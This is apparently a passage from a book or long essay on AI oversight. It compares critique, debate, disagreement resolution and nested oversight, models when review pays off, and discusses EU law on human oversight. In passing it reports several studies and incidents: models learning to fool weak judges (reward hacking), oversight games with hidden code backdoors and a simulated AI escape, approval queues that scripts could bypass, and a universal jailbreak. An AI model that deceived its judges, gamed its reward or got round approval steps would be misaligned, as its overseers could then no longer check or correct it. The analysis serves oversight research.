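If no human could judge an output, extra hours don't help, and a useful method has to raise the highest accuracy reviewers can reach. If reviewers only lack time, it has to help them reach the same accuracy sooner. A reviewer with ten minutes per output will miss a defect that takes two days to find, just as they would miss one that nobody could find. But the distinction matters to an overseer who could allow more time for the few outputs with the most at stake.

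Suppose the ordinary reviewer in the running example takes three minutes per output. A method that cut this to one minute without changing accuracy would save about 3,300 over the 10,000 outputs. A method that still took three minutes but caught the last 20 defects would save 2,000. If each defect cost 1,000 instead of 100, catching those 20 would save 20,000, while the time saving would still be worth about 3,300.

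### Critique, consultancy, debate and nested oversight

In *critique*, an AI system produces an answer, another AI model looks for faults in it, and the judge considers the answer and the criticism before giving a verdict. For example, the critic might name an input that makes a program fail, and the judge can run the program on that input to check. Critique relies on the judge to tell a real fault from an invented one, which is often easier than finding a fault unaided.

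AI critics sometimes notice things that people don't. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms had no human counterpart. But AI reviewers overlapped with each other much more than human reviewers did (21.0% compared with 3.1%), so a second AI critic may add little to the first.

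In *consultancy*, one AI model, the consultant, argues for one answer, and the judge can usually question it. This is similar to questioning a chatbot that defends its last answer. In many experiments, researchers make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. In *open consultancy*, the consultant chooses which answer to argue for. Consultancy relies on the judge to find the weaknesses in a one-sided case without help, and researchers mostly use it as a baseline for debate.

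In *debate*, two AI models argue for opposing answers, usually over several rounds, and the judge picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in 2018, on the theory that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. The judge doesn't have to know the answer, but has to recognise the better argument. Debate also relies on the models really opposing each other, because they could deceive the judge if they cooperated.

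In *nested oversight*, a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one. If the stronger model passes, it becomes trusted and checks a still stronger model. People then only need to judge the first model directly. But every model in the chain has to be good enough to judge the next, and one mistake can leave an untrustworthy model checking those above it.

### Reducing a dispute to small claims

Debate could save a judge time by letting the judge check only part of an argument. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes a version with cross-examination. One debater works through a long computation, making a claim about each step, and the other can stop at any step and dispute the claim. The judge settles only that claim, and whoever was right about it wins the debate. If the opponent can find the faulty step, the judge may need to check one step instead of thousands.

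*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) calculates how much of a debate the judge has to read. If an efficient debate can settle a yes-or-no question about *n* bits of data, the judge needs to inspect only a number of bits proportional to log *n*. Going from a thousand bits of data to a million therefore only doubles the number of bits to inspect.

These results require a question that breaks down into claims the judge can settle. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) write in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that the best earlier protocol works for problems with sufficiently stable decompositions, roughly those where small errors in the parts don't overturn the overall answer. Many practical questions may not break down so neatly. For example, whether a company should enter a new market may depend on how dozens of uncertain estimates combine.

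People also make mistakes on small claims. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, model a reviewer who accepts a claim after it passes enough checks and rejects it as soon as it fails one. With more checks, the reviewer is less likely to accept a false claim but more likely to reject a true one by mistake. If a person carries out each check correctly 98% of the time, a true claim passes all of its checks about 90% of the time when there are five, but only about 36% of the time when there are 50.

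Small checks work best when each one has a good chance of exposing any error. For example, a quick random test of whether someone has multiplied two large tables of numbers correctly catches a wrong result at least half the time, so five such tests miss at most one wrong result in 32. Zhang and colleagues show that, with the same total effort, a person could meet the paper's accuracy targets by running five tests but not by redoing the multiplication. However, they assumed rather than measured how demanding each task is. They also cite experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. Judgements of individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdicts were unreliable.

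### When one critique helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a critic helps a weaker AI model judge a stronger model's answers. The researchers used 976 programming contest problems and 120 logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark so they could check the answers automatically. In open consultancy, the stronger model solved a problem and defended its solution. In their version of debate, a critic also read the solution and chose whether to agree with it.

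The judges were scored with *macro-F1*, the average of their F1 scores for right answers and for wrong answers. Each F1 score combines how often the judge is correct when it gives that verdict with the share of such answers it recognises. A judge can't score well by approving everything, because it would recognise none of the wrong answers.

Adding the critic raised macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings and made no clear difference in the other two. In the three that improved, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while the share of right answers they rejected stayed about the same.

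The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critics were about as good as the judges at this, and the judges did less of their own checking when they had a critic. One of these judges, gpt-oss-20B, worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and the three successful pairings also used the most capable models.

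Further rounds of argument didn't help. In the successful pairings, 94–99% of verdicts were the same whether judges saw only the opening statements or the full debate. An overseer can therefore get most of the benefit from one critique. If a critique raised the ordinary reviewer's sensitivity from 90% to 98% without adding false alarms, it would gain 0.16 per output. That would be worthwhile if the critique were free to produce and reading and checking it added less than about a minute to a three-minute review.

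Developers also use verdicts to train AI systems, which can then learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a weaker model judged a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model's answers to math problems. Without a critic, the stronger model quickly learned to fool the judge. Training with debate prevented this and made up 45% of the performance shortfall from weak supervision. But a critic can also learn to fool the judge if researchers don't constrain it. Elasky and colleagues tested only verdicts on finished answers, so extra rounds of debate might still be useful in training.

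### Debates with human and AI judges

Early experiments on debate had mixed results. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates didn't help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate worked better than consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. Khan and colleagues reported similar gains in 2024, including with AI judges. But Kenton and colleagues found in the same year that debate didn't consistently do better than letting the judge answer alone when the judge had the same information as the debaters. Much of the earlier benefit may therefore have come from debaters quoting a text the judge hadn't seen.

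Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate without a hidden text. Across five experiments, 507 non-experts judged claims about little-known science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The researchers balanced each group so that about half the participants started with a false belief about the general topic. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words, so most people could read the debate in about three minutes.

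Accuracy in the debate group rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% afterwards, while accuracy in the consultancy group fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The rise after debate was statistically significant, but it doesn't show that debate is better than consultancy. Judging by the percentages, the groups had only about 92 and 80 people, so the nine-point difference between their final scores could easily be due to chance. The debate group also started ten points lower. If some of that gap was bad luck, the group would probably have improved somewhat on a second attempt even without the debate.

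People who were more confident after the debate were also more often right. Across the debate group and another group that read the same kind of debate, 61.3% of all judgements were correct, compared with 75.0% of those made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Only 28% of judgements met that threshold, but an overseer could accept these and send the rest to an expert. However, the Microsoft study of agents' work found that confidence isn't always a reliable guide.

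Panels did better than individuals. When Carro and colleagues combined the judgements of small groups, giving more weight to confident members, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% afterwards. Discussion after the debate did not significantly improve accuracy. A panel of three takes three times as many hours as one judge, so an overseer with a fixed number of reviewer hours could review only a third as many outputs.

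The results for AI judges were mixed. The table shows the share of correct answers when researchers didn't give the model a starting belief.

| AI judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72% | 48% |

Only the improvement for GPT-5.2 and the decline for Gemma were statistically significant. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge new information, and that most of these models had little to gain because they already knew the relevant facts. Results were also mixed when models were told to start from a false belief. After debate, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 4% to 20%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13% to 8%.

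An overseer therefore can't assume that a method tested with human judges will work with AI judges, or the reverse. Each of the study's claims was also simple enough to fit in one statement, and the researchers wrote them without expert review. Judging a long agent task may be quite different.

### Letting the AI models resolve their disagreement

Jiang and colleagues propose having two AI models try to agree instead of arguing for fixed positions. Each model reads the other's argument, identifies the point their disagreement depends on, and either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, then a weaker model gives the verdict.

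Jiang and colleagues tested this method, *disagreement resolution*, on 620 expert-level questions where exactly one of the two consultants was initially right. The table shows results averaged over two weak judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

| Share of answers that were right | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---:|---:|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% |
| Judge after debate | 52.2% | 46.3% |
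| Judge after reading two separate arguments | 59.3% | 54.6% |
| Judge after disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% |
| Stronger consultant alone | 64.4% | 64.9% |

Overall, judges were right 62.1% of the time with disagreement resolution and 49.2% with debate. Tossing a coin to choose between the consultants' original answers would have made them right half the time, so debate did not help these judges decide which consultant to believe. They would have been right 64.6% of the time if they had always accepted the stronger consultant's answer, but an overseer would first need some trusted labels to find out which consultant was stronger.

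Jiang and colleagues' theory helps to explain these results. If the judge accepts any answer the consultants agree on, then

judge's accuracy ≈ *P*(consultants agree on the right answer) + *P*(they still disagree) × *q*,

where *q* is the chance that the judge picks the right side of a remaining disagreement. In debate, the consultants never agree, so accuracy is about *q*. With disagreement resolution, they agreed at least 96% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. The outcome therefore depended almost entirely on the consultants.

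Disagreement resolution works better than debate when the judge is weak, but worse when the judge could have picked the right side of a debate. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as consultants, the weakest judges did 6.3 percentage points better with disagreement resolution than with debate, while two groups of stronger judges did 3.7 and 2.8 points worse.

A judge who almost always accepts an agreed answer provides little protection if the consultants agree on a wrong one. Jiang and colleagues call this an "agreement trap". They assume the consultants are honest. They also excluded questions that both consultants got wrong from the start, so their test doesn't measure the risk from mistakes that AI models share.

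### Oversight as a game

How large can the gap between the overseer and the system become before oversight fails? Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, study this with games between an overseer, which they call the Guard, and an opponent trying to get past it, which they call Houdini. They give each player an *Elo rating*, a measure of skill from chess. If *G* is the Guard's rating in the game and *H* is Houdini's, then

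*P*(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10ᵈ), where *d* = (*H* − *G*)/400.

Players with equal ratings each win half the time, and a Guard 400 points behind wins one game in 11.

Engels and colleagues use a model's Chatbot Arena rating to measure its general ability, which they distinguish from its skill in a particular game. They assume that skill stays flat until the model is capable enough to play the game, then rises steadily with general ability, and levels off once the model plays as well as anyone can. If the skill of Houdini, the system being overseen, rises faster than that of the Guard, its overseer, oversight gets harder as both become more capable.

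The table shows the four games. The last column is the estimated chance that nested oversight with the best number of levels succeeds when the strongest model is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability.

| Game | What the overseer does | Who gains more from general ability | Nested success |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Mafia | Five players try to identify a secret opponent | Overseer | 13.5% |
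| Debate | A judge chooses between two debaters | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A model looks for a fault hidden in a program | Opponent | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor tries to stop a simulated AI from escaping | Overseer | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% success rate is barely better than chance, because a judge who guesses wins half of all debates. Elasky and colleagues cite it as the highest of the four games, but a player who guesses almost never wins the other three, so the large gap makes debate seem more successful than it is.

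Nested oversight succeeds only if every level succeeds, so Engels and colleagues multiply together each level's chance of success. Adding a level makes the gap at each level smaller but creates another chance to fail. The next table applies their formula to a gap of 400 points in general ability, assuming that game skill rises point for point with general ability. The first column shows how many points better an overseer is at the game than an opponent of the same general ability.

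| Overseer's advantage | One level | Two levels | Three levels |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 9.1% | 5.8% | 3.2% |
| 400 | 50.0% | 57.7% | 55.7% |
| 800 | 90.9% | 94.0% | 93.8% |

Adding levels of review makes failure more likely when the reviewer has no advantage. With an advantage of 400 or 800 points, a second level helps a little, but a third undoes some of that gain. Designing the task so that checking is easier than deceiving helps much more than adding levels.

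The games leave out much of what happens in real oversight. Engels and colleagues told models to deceive instead of studying models that had learned to, and a role-played escape is very different from a real one. The hidden faults only had to get past automated tests and an AI inspector, so many would be obvious to a person. More capable models won more often because their faults were more likely to work, not because they were better at disguising the ones that did.

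Multiplying the chances assumes that the levels are independent, and Engels and colleagues acknowledge that errors could compound or partly cancel out if the levels are linked. The ratings also don't measure the overseer's time, so they can't show whether a person would do better by spending ten more minutes on an output or by adding another AI checker.

### Why these gains may not carry over to rare defects

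In most of these experiments, a large share of the answers were wrong. One of the two sides in a debate is always wrong, and in Elasky and colleagues' tests, the stronger models alone solved 60–74% of the problems. In the running example, only 2% of outputs are defective, so the same improvement in accuracy could be worth much less.

In the October 2026 study, people reached 57.6% accuracy after debate. A judge who was that accurate on both good and defective outputs would flag 57.6% of defects and 42.4% of good outputs. The ratio of sensitivity to false-alarm rate would be about 1.4, well below the 4.9 needed to make a flag worth acting on. Even an accuracy of 75% would give a ratio of only 3. The judge would need to be right about 83% of the time for a flag to be worth acting on, even if the reviews were free. This comparison is rough, because choosing between two statements isn't the same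 task as flagging outputs.

F1 scores include precision, so they also fall as defects become rarer. The ordinary reviewer's F1 score for defects would be 0.90 if 35% of outputs were defective, but it is only 0.41 when 2% are. A reviewer can therefore score high on a test with many wrong answers and still raise unreliable flags in ordinary use.

Small increases in false alarms also matter more. A critique that raised the ordinary reviewer's sensitivity by 8 points would catch 16 more defects and save 1,600. If it also raised the false-alarm rate by 1.6 points, blocking good outputs would cancel almost all of that saving. A test with 120 puzzles and about 73 right answers could easily miss this increase, because wrongly rejecting one more right answer raises the false-alarm rate by about 1.4 points.

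Debates with assigned sides create a further problem when nearly all outputs are good, because one model would have to argue against each of the 9,800 good outputs. If it won one in five of those debates, the false alarms would lose 19,600, almost as much as catching every defect would save. A critic that is free to agree, as in Elasky and colleagues' experiment, reduces this risk because it doesn't have to invent an objection to good work.

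Average accuracy also doesn't show whether the judge catches the most serious defects. An AI system trying to get a harmful output past the judge could choose a kind that the judge evaluates poorly. Carro and colleagues assigned the claims their debaters defended, so their results show how judges perform on average, but not how they perform against an opponent that chooses which claims to defend.

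Zhang and colleagues' method limits the chance of accepting any particular false claim, but only if each check has a known chance of exposing it. In one of their examples, an organiser checks a conference schedule for conflicts by picking one requirement at random. If there are 50 requirements and only one fails, a single check has a 2% chance of finding the failure. The organiser would need 149 such checks to have a 95% chance of finding it, so checking all 50 requirements once would be quicker.

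## What a reviewer must be able to do about a bad output

Better methods can make verdicts more accurate, but the value formula has so far assumed that the reviewer blocks every flagged output before it does harm. Often the reviewer can't. They might read a chatbot's answer the day after a customer relied on it, or flag a code change that a manager then approves anyway.

### Six kinds of power

A reviewer who finds a bad output may be able to do one or more of the following.

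| Power | Example | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Block | A programmer rejects a code change | One output, before it takes effect |
| Correct | An editor fixes a wrong figure in an AI-written summary | One output, usually before it takes effect |
| Undo | A bank unfreezes an account that an agent froze by mistake | One output, after it has taken effect |
| Halt the system | An operator switches off a chatbot | All outputs from then on |
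| Change the system | A company replaces the outdated refund policy in a chatbot's instructions | Later outputs |
| Inform | A reviewer reports a fault to an engineer who can do one of these things | Depends on the engineer |

Blocking an output or correcting it in time prevents all of its harm, but correcting it also keeps its value. In the running example, blocking a good output loses 10 in value because someone has to do without it. If a corrected output is as useful as a good one, correcting the 180 defects that the ordinary reviewer flags is worth 1,800 more than blocking them, minus the work of correcting them. Undoing an output happens later and may not remove all the harm. A bank can unfreeze an account in a minute, but the customer may already have missed a rent payment.

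Halting the system loses the good outputs along with the bad. In the running example, as calculated earlier, halting is worthwhile only if more than 9.1% of outputs are defective. A reviewer who can only halt the system therefore shouldn't do so for an ordinary defect. Halting makes sense if the defect rate may have jumped or if the next defect could be disastrous.

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, count passing a problem to someone else as an intervention, alongside overwriting a decision or changing the system's inputs. How much passing a problem on achieves depends on the recipient. If an engineer reads 60% of a reviewer's reports and acts on 60% of those, only 36% of the reports lead to action.

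### Power over one output and power over the system

A reviewer can sometimes change the system even when they can't change the output they are reading. For example, someone who reads last week's chatbot conversations can't take back the answers, but may be able to get the refund policy replaced before next week.

Suppose again that the 200 defects in the running example all come from two flaws. Reviewing a random 500 outputs, at a cost of 250, will then almost certainly expose both. If the system will produce another 10,000 outputs, fixing both flaws first would prevent another 200 defects, saving 20,000 before the cost of diagnosing and fixing them. By comparison, screening the whole first batch is worth 8,100.

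Some reviewers can reject individual outputs but can't change the system that produces them. A bank employee may be able to reject each mistaken account freeze but not change the rule that triggers them, so the same mistake returns every day. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) suggests that, for an AI tool that assesses university applications, it may be enough if the overseer can override or disregard a recommendation and report the problem to the tool's provider. The overseer then has direct power over each output and indirect power over the system.

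### When review stops paying

Let *α* be the chance that someone acts on a flag, and *r* the share of a defect's harm that they can still prevent when they do. The value of screening per output is then

*α*(*btrL* − (1 − *b*)*fK*) − *c*.

*α* multiplies both the savings and the losses from false alarms, because an ignored flag neither prevents harm nor blocks good work. *r* multiplies only the savings. The review costs the same whatever happens afterwards. The table gives the value per output for the ordinary reviewer.

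| Chance that someone acts on a flag (*α*) | All harm preventable (*r* = 1) | 70% preventable | 40% preventable |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 0.81 | 0.27 | −0.27 |
| 70% | 0.42 | 0.04 | −0.34 |
| 40% | 0.02 | −0.19 | −0.41 |
| 0% | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

Review loses money when *α* is below 0.38, even if every action comes in time. If someone acts on every flag, review also loses money when *r* is below 0.55, including when *r* is 0.4. When *r* is below about 0.27, the overseer should ignore the flags even if the reviews are free, because false alarms lose more money than late action saves.

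Greater accuracy can't make up for a complete lack of power to act. If either *α* or *r* is zero, every reviewer has a value of −0.50 or less per output. A perfect reviewer is worth 2*αr* − 0.50 per output, so even perfect verdicts are worthwhile only if *αr* exceeds 0.25. Suppose the overseer acts on 30% of flags, always in time. The ordinary reviewer's value is then −0.11 per output. A perfect reviewer would raise the value to 0.10, but acting on 60% of the ordinary reviewer's flags would raise it to 0.29.

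But if a reviewer's flags are not worth acting on, the bracket in the formula is negative, so giving the reviewer more power to act (a higher *α*) increases the loss.

The threshold of 0.38 also depends on the assumption that people ignore right and wrong flags equally often. In the earlier example of two-stage review, a second person removes most of the false alarms. The overseer then acts on only 31% of the flags, but review is worth 1.04 per output, more than if the overseer acted on all of them. A low *α* is therefore a warning sign only if the ignored flags include many real defects.

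Developers at OpenAI change their code in response to 52.7% of the automated reviewer's comments, which is a rough measure of *α*. If they ignored the rest at random, a reviewer as accurate as the ordinary one would be worth 0.19 per output with the running example's losses. They probably ignore wrong comments more often than right ones, so ignoring comments should reduce the reviewer's value by less than this estimate implies.

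### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues call a person's oversight effective if it reduces risk, and argue that this requires four things:

- *Causal power*: the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- *Epistemic access*: the person knows enough to recognise a risk and choose an action that reduces it.
- *Self-control*: the person can decide on any of the available actions and carry it out.
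- *Fitting intentions*: the person wants to reduce the risk, while giving proper weight to other interests.

In the formula, causal power determines *α* and *r*, while epistemic access mainly affects *t* and *f*. A failure of either of the other two conditions can lower any of these. Someone who monitors a fleet of self-driving vehicles may get so bored that their mind wanders, which Sterz and colleagues treat as a lack of self-control. An HR manager who has to check a hiring tool for fairness but also invite the strongest candidates has conflicting aims. Accountability can also backfire, because reviewers who have to write a report each time they override the system may let some bad outputs through to avoid justifying themselves.

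On this account, a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for reducing the risk. Someone with no causal power does not have that responsibility, even if their name is on the approval.

The four conditions come from a conceptual argument, not an experiment. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and do not specify how much is enough. An overseer who can estimate the losses can use the value formula to calculate one answer, such as the minimum *α* of 0.38 in the running example.

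### A late stop button, a useless veto and too little time

Suppose a stop button takes effect an hour after someone presses it. If a factory robot is about to hit a worker, *r* is zero for that injury, although the button may still prevent the next one. For the first injury, the button is what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option", which only seems to let a person make a difference. But an hour's delay hardly matters for a wrong price that would otherwise stay on a website all day. If harm builds up evenly over *T* hours and the action takes effect after *h* hours, then

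*r* = 1 − *h*/*T*.

For the wrong price, *r* is 0.96. For harm that would be complete in two hours, *r* is 0.5, which is too low for the ordinary reviewer to be worth paying.

A veto that managers always overrule is also a pseudo-option, because *α* is zero. An option that is merely unattractive, such as halting a whole production line, is still real. An overseer sees only what happened to past vetoes, so if managers have overruled a reviewer three times, the reviewer may have been wrong each time. If managers have overruled all 20 of a reviewer's vetoes, the overseer can be 95% confident that they would uphold fewer than about 14% of similar vetoes. An expert could then check the 20 outputs, which would show whether the reviewer lacks accuracy or power.

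A reviewer's authority to act on a bad output is of little use without enough time to check the outputs. An employee who reviews 300 proposed account freezes in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each. In their workshops, Faas and colleagues gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. The researchers set the time limit, so it doesn't show how much time overseers get at work.

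Time pressure can undermine two of the conditions. A hurried reviewer may be able to override the system but not know when to, which is a lack of epistemic access. If the chance to override lasts only a split second, the reviewer also lacks causal power. Putting the relevant evidence on one screen helps the reviewer know when to override, but giving them time to do it requires a longer delay before the output takes effect.

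### Testing whether a rejection stops anything

A system can sometimes bypass an approval step that its diagram shows as a barrier. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* reports this problem in an approval queue that its author built so that certain decisions would always wait for a person. Some components were missing, so scripts could bypass the queue. The queue also didn't properly check how it built commands, which made it less certain that what ran was what a person had approved.

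Another of her safeguards was supposed to stop an agent from changing code until someone had reproduced the fault. When a program it relied on was missing, the safeguard let changes through. Engineers call this *failing open*. These two cases show that a reviewer can lose all power over an output without noticing, but not how common such failures are.

The book recommends testing the approval step in an isolated copy of the system. The tester rejects an action, changes it, cancels it and lets the request time out, then checks what actually ran. They also remove each component the step depends on and look for other routes to the same action. The test should use the reviewer's own account, because an administrator may be able to stop things the reviewer can't.

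Reviewers also need access to the evidence, tools for intervening, and enough time to use them. For example, an engineer may have permission to cancel a software release but be unable to see the settings that make it dangerous. According to the book, a company that holds someone responsible for more than they can control should either give them the means they lack or move the responsibility to someone who already has those means.

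### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, including those used in areas such as hiring and credit, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its outputs and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to interrupt the whole system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe state. The Act requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate".

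When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum uses if they consider it disproportionate.

The European Commission's *Article 26* adds duties for *deployers*, the organisations that use these systems. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A deployer that has reason to think a system presents a serious enough risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend the system and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. This duty falls on the organisation, so an individual reviewer may have power over single outputs but depend on someone else to halt the system.

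Sterz and colleagues find that these articles reflect their first three conditions but contain little about fitting intentions. They also criticise Article 14 as a loose list that mixes concrete demands, such as a stop button, with vague ones. For example, it mentions interpreting outputs but not understanding inputs. It also doesn't specify how quickly the stop button must work or how many defects reviewers must catch.

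These duties don't apply yet. Those for the listed high-risk uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days earlier, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety laws.

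With some exceptions, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. An organisation might try to avoid this rule by adding a person who approves everything. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* argues that companies can avoid the GDPR's protections merely by setting up human review departments, whose reviewers have little power.

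Under guidelines that EU data protection authorities adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018, human involvement in a decision must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. If a person routinely accepts the system's result without any real influence on it, the decision still counts as solely automated. But the guidelines set no minimum accuracy, so a reviewer with real authority could satisfy them and still miss most mistakes.

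Records of how long each decision took and what the reviewer opened would be better evidence of real review than an approval rate. If someone approved 1,000 account freezes in ten minutes, they can't have considered all the relevant data about each customer.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents from around the world: 23 proposed or enacted laws, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents on two controversial types of risk-assessment tool in the United States. Some policies restrict decisions made without any human involvement, as the GDPR does. Others require a person to make the final decision, as Canada does for federal agencies' high-risk systems, or require "meaningful human review", as Washington State does for some uses of facial recognition.

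Green finds two flaws in these policies. First, most research suggests people can't reliably do what the policies ask of them. Second, as a result, the promise of human oversight makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable, and when something goes wrong, a low-level employee takes the blame instead of the agency or the vendor.

The second flaw can leave an agency worse off than if it had no review. Suppose the agency would accept only a system with a 2% defect rate if nobody reviewed its outputs, but accepts one with a 5% rate because people will review them. If someone acts on only 30% of the ordinary reviewer's flags, the agency loses about 4.3 per output, including the cost of review, compared with 2.0 for the better system without review.

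As an alternative, Green proposes *institutional oversight* in two stages. An agency would first have to justify in writing its use of the algorithm and show evidence that any planned human oversight works. It would then have to publish this justification and get approval through a democratic process before using the algorithm. If the algorithm violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, the agency shouldn't use it even with a human reviewer. Green defines human oversight as judgement at the moment of a specific decision, so his proposal moves the main safeguard from control over individual outputs to control over whether the agency uses the system.

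Policymakers still often choose human review. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) says it is quickly becoming the default safeguard for government AI in the United States, in both the White House's policy framework and new state laws.

Sterz and colleagues accept that the evidence on human oversight is mixed, but think it is too early to dismiss oversight. They cite studies in which people caught automated systems' mistakes, and others in which better design helped. In one approach, the AI system offers a short list of answers that very probably includes the right one, and the person must choose from it. For some tasks, limiting people's power in this way made the final decisions more accurate, presumably because the list ruled out some of their own mistakes.

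*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* accepts Green's view that whoever deploys a system should have to show that its reviewers can do their job, but doubts that his negative conclusion extends to code. A code reviewer can see exactly what would change, run tests and delay the change until they are satisfied. Someone deciding on welfare benefits may have no comparable way to check a prediction about a family. In Anthropic's experiment, testers approved most of the dangerous commands although they could have read and rejected each one, which suggests that these advantages are not enough if people don't use them. A programmer who sets aside an hour to review one code change may be more careful than those testers were.

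## Whether a reviewer who cannot intervene adds oversight

Suppose a company lets an outside researcher read its chatbot's conversations. The researcher can't correct an answer, switch the chatbot off or order anyone else to do so. One argument against calling this oversight goes as follows:

1. Oversight exists to reduce risk.
2. Reducing a risk requires changing what happens.
3. A mere observer changes nothing.
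4. A mere observer therefore doesn't oversee.

Sterz and colleagues make nearly this argument when they treat causal power as a condition of effective oversight. They take the main aim of oversight to be reducing risk, and write that being a "mere observer", who could only watch the harm happen, isn't enough.

Their conclusion, though, is only that an observer isn't an *effective* overseer, which leaves open that the observer is an ineffective one. Baum and Laux reserve the term for people who can really intervene. This part of the dispute is about how to define "overseer", but someone deciding whether to pay for review mainly needs to know whether the observer makes harm less likely.

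The first premise is debatable because oversight can have other aims. Sterz and colleagues mention accountability, for example, and an observer can help establish who was at fault after a failure. The second premise is more secure. Learning that a system is safer than people feared lowers their estimate of the risk, but the system will do just as much harm as before unless someone makes a different decision.

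The third premise is the weakest, because it assumes that a reviewer who cannot intervene changes nothing. People often change things by telling someone else. Sterz and colleagues allow for this, since they require only a sufficient causal connection to the system or its effects.

### Where the causal path runs

Suppose the researcher notices that the chatbot is quoting an outdated refund policy. The table gives five things that could happen next.

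| What happens | Causal path to later answers | Who holds the power |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads the researcher's report | None | The operator, who doesn't know |
| The operator reads the report | The operator's decision | The operator |
| The researcher publishes the report | Pressure from customers, journalists or regulators | They do, and then the operator |
| The developer trains the next model on the researcher's verdicts | The training process | Whoever decides what to train on |
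| Staff wrongly believe the researcher can punish them, so they check the policies | The staff's belief | The staff |

The third premise is clearly true only when nobody reads the report. In the other four cases, the researcher still has no authority over the chatbot, but the review may change its later answers.

Publishing is a partial exception because the researcher controls whether to publish. If the company can forbid publication, the researcher depends on the company's willingness to act.

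### Evidence for someone else's decision

Many institutions separate investigating from deciding. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes but can't order an airline to change anything. It makes recommendations, and the Department of Transportation must by law respond within 90 days to any it receives. Few people would deny that the Board adds to the oversight of aviation.

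The same arrangement exists for AI. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and, after six hours of expert work, found a universal jailbreak, a general way of getting round them. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), OpenAI says it has dealt with the problem and that its own outside testers confirmed this. The institute's finding apparently led to a repair, but the institute couldn't properly test the final version to make sure that the repair worked.

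How likely must the decision-maker be to listen? When the ordinary reviewer screens outputs, someone has to act on at least 38% of the flags. Much less is enough when the verdicts inform a decision about the whole system. In the earlier stop-or-continue example, 100 reviews cost 50 and gain about 11,450 if the operator follows the result. If the operator follows a recommendation to stop with probability *q*, and otherwise keeps the system running, the reviews are worth

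11,450*q* − 50.

This is positive if *q* is above about 0.4%. An adviser whose warnings succeed one time in ten would still gain about 1,100. However, an operator who earns money from the system may welcome every favourable report and ignore the one that recommends stopping, in which case *q* is zero.

This reply defeats the third premise, but it doesn't make the observer an overseer in their own right, because the observer contributes to oversight only if someone else has the power to intervene.

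### Deterrence by a reviewer with no power

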